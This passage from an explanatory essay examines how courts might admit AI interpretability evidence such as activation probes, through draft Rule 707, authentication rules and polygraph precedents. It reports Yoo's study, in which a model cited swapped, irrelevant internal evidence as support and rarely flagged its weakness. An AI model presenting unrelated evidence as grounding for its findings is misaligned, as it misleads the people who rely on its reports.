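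The judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* reports that only the Justice Department voted against publishing it. The comments were mixed. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" covered too much evidence, and some wanted to require an expert in every case. Others feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this".

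On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, and instead revised the draft and set it aside for further study. The revised draft covers "artificial intelligence", defined broadly enough to include a probe because a probe makes predictions. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. The party offering the evidence must also give the other side reasonable notice.

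Under the draft's explanatory note, if nobody can explain how a system works, the court should usually find that the party offering its output hasn't shown the method to be reliable. But that party can overcome the problem by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving, for example through validation studies, that it makes few errors. So a party could get an opaque model's output admitted without any evidence from activations. The probe's arithmetic is simple, but that doesn't explain why its weights should track deference to a cardiologist.

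Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt has proposed a different solution, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). He would treat AI statements as hearsay when an ordinary witness repeats them in court, and use the existing hearsay rules to decide which to admit. The committee doubts that the hearsay rule fits, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a model. Still, Bellin's approach suits written reasoning well. Without a probe, the hospital would naturally have someone read out the model's account of how it counted the points, and the hint experiments show how unreliable such accounts can be.

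The committee met again in Boston on 15 October 2026, opening with a panel on deepfakes that Brinsa (2026) describes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*. It does not seem to have decided to advance Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already put any version of Rule 707 more than three years from taking effect. The hospital should therefore prepare for Rule 702.

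### Authenticity and access

The hospital also has to show that the activations came from the patient's case. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the hospital claims. Testimony from the engineer who runs the logging system would usually be enough. The hospital could also describe the recording process and show that it produces accurate results, or have a qualified person certify the records in writing under Rule 902(13). None of this makes the probe's conclusion reliable, as the committee points out in its note on Rule 707. Signed logs and re-execution can provide much stronger proof of origin than Rule 901 requires, and a hospital that expects a challenge should have them.

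The committee is keeping a stricter draft, Rule 901(c), in reserve for deepfakes. A party that challenged an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that generative AI had fabricated it. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. There is little pressure to adopt the draft yet, because only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The draft probably wouldn't help the patient, because the hospital could mislead the court without fabricating anything, by presenting real activations from a different run. She could still use some of the warning signs that the committee's reporter has suggested for deepfakes, which by Brinsa's account include inconsistent timestamps and gaps in the chain of custody.

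The patient's expert will want to test the report. Federal rules require the hospital's expert to disclose the facts and data behind the opinion. A judge can also order the hospital to produce electronic records or allow tests on them, and can limit who sees trade secrets. A proper test would need the full prompt and answer, access to the same version of the model, the probe's weights and threshold, and the labelled runs used to build and validate the probe. The patient's expert should also ask for every other probe the hospital tried.

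There is some precedent for this. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court held that a murder defendant was entitled to the source code of a program that had analysed DNA evidence against him, subject to an order keeping the code secret. Under the draft note to Rule 707, a court should consider access for opponents and independent evaluators. The note also mentions what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce its output.

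A hospital that uses a closed model may have none of these things to provide. If the vendor has also retired the model, neither side can rerun it on the case. When a party loses electronic records it should have kept for a foreseeable lawsuit, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a Justice Department memo of 3 December directs prosecutors in criminal investigations to consider whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI system did. The memo gives companies a reason to keep prompts, outputs and model versions, though it creates no new legal duty.

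A regulator that wants to keep its probe private might do better to use the probe only to choose which files to investigate, and bring the results of swaps to court instead.

### Polygraphs and brain scans

Courts have mostly been hostile to machines meant to reveal what a person is thinking. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld Military Rule of Evidence 707, which bans polygraph evidence and is unrelated to the AI proposal of the same number. Edward Scheffer, an airman, had tested positive for methamphetamine, but an Air Force polygraph examiner reported no deception when he denied using drugs since enlisting. The Court upheld the ban mainly because experts disagreed so deeply about whether polygraphs are reliable. Four justices added that jurors might give the result too much weight and neglect their duty to judge who is telling the truth.

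*United States v. Semrau* (2012) is closer to the hospital's case. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist on trial for health care fraud, offered brain scans to show that he believed his billing had been honest. The method was testable and researchers had published studies of it, both of which count in its favour under *Daubert*. But nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory. Most volunteers in the laboratory had lied because a researcher told them to, and few were as old as Semrau. One of his first two scans indicated deception. His expert blamed fatigue, scanned him again and got a better result. The expert also conceded that the method could assess only whether Semrau was truthful overall, not whether any particular answer was true. The trial court excluded the scans, and the appeals court agreed.

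A probe report could have each of these weaknesses. The hospital may have trained its probe on deviations it instructed the model to make, then used the probe on a case involving an unfamiliar kind of patient. It may have tried again after an unfavourable result. It may also know only how well the probe performs overall.

The comparison with brain scans fails on measurement. A scanner tracks blood flow, an indirect and noisy sign of nerve cell activity, while activations are the numbers the network itself computed. Semrau was scanned years after he sent the bills, but the hospital's expert can use activations recorded during the decision or recompute them to within rounding error. The patient's expert can then repeat the run, and can use a swap to do something much like removing a belief to see whether the decision changes. No one could recreate Semrau's state of mind when he sent the bills,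 or remove one of his beliefs to see whether he would still have sent them.

These advantages don't strengthen the inference from measurement to conclusion. A polygraph can record pulse and breathing accurately, but an honest person who is afraid of being disbelieved may produce the same readings as a liar. Similarly, a probe trained to detect deference may instead respond to the model's uncertainty about borderline blood pressure. Swaps help with this problem, so they give the hospital its best argument that a court should treat activation evidence differently from a lie detector. The four justices' worry in *Scheffer* also applies less directly, because the model isn't a witness whose honesty the jury has to judge, though jurors might still trust the number too much.

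### Do readers use such evidence well?

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how evidence from inside a model affects the reports that rely on it. A language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote the reports. It had to identify the issues in 60 passages from laws and other policy documents on AI, and cite evidence for its findings. It wrote one report on each passage under each of ten conditions, for a total of 600. In some conditions, Qwen also received evidence about how another model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage, such as labels of sparse autoencoder features and word predictions from Gemma's middle layers.

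Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. A high score is good on every measure except misuse, which covers overreading the evidence, citing too much of it or relying on irrelevant internal evidence:

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected quotations and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
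| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Misuse rose from 1.00 to 2.50 partly because a writer who has no internal evidence can't misuse it. The fall in grounding is more informative. Reports were less well grounded in 53 of the 60 cases when internal evidence replaced the quotations and notes. Reports were most useful when writers had both kinds of evidence, but those writers received about 23 items on average, compared with three for the quotations and notes alone.

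In another condition, Yoo secretly replaced the internal evidence with evidence from a different case. The reports cited almost as many items as before. Of the 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, because the model could still work out the right findings from the passage. Only three of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A hospital's expert could make the same mistake by attaching another patient's activations to a report and reaching a sensible conclusion from the referral letter. A judge who checked only whether the conclusion was plausible would not notice the error.

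Yoo tested no judges, jurors or human auditors, and a small model may be easier to mislead than they are. The task also differs from the hospital's case because the passage contained the right answer, while the patient's letter doesn't reveal whether the model deferred to the cardiologist. Research on brain scans provides some evidence about people. In 2011 David McCabe and colleagues gave mock jurors a summary of a murder trial. Jurors were more likely to convict if they read that a brain scan had caught the defendant lying than if they read that a polygraph had. The difference disappeared when a cross-examination challenged the scan's validity.

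That is a reason to give the patient's lawyer the means to make such a challenge, including an expert who can rerun the model. A judge could also appoint a neutral expert and use Yoo's method. The expert would receive the patient's letter with several sets of activations, only one of them from her case, and write a conclusion for each before learning which was hers. If the conclusions were all the same, they probably came from the letter.
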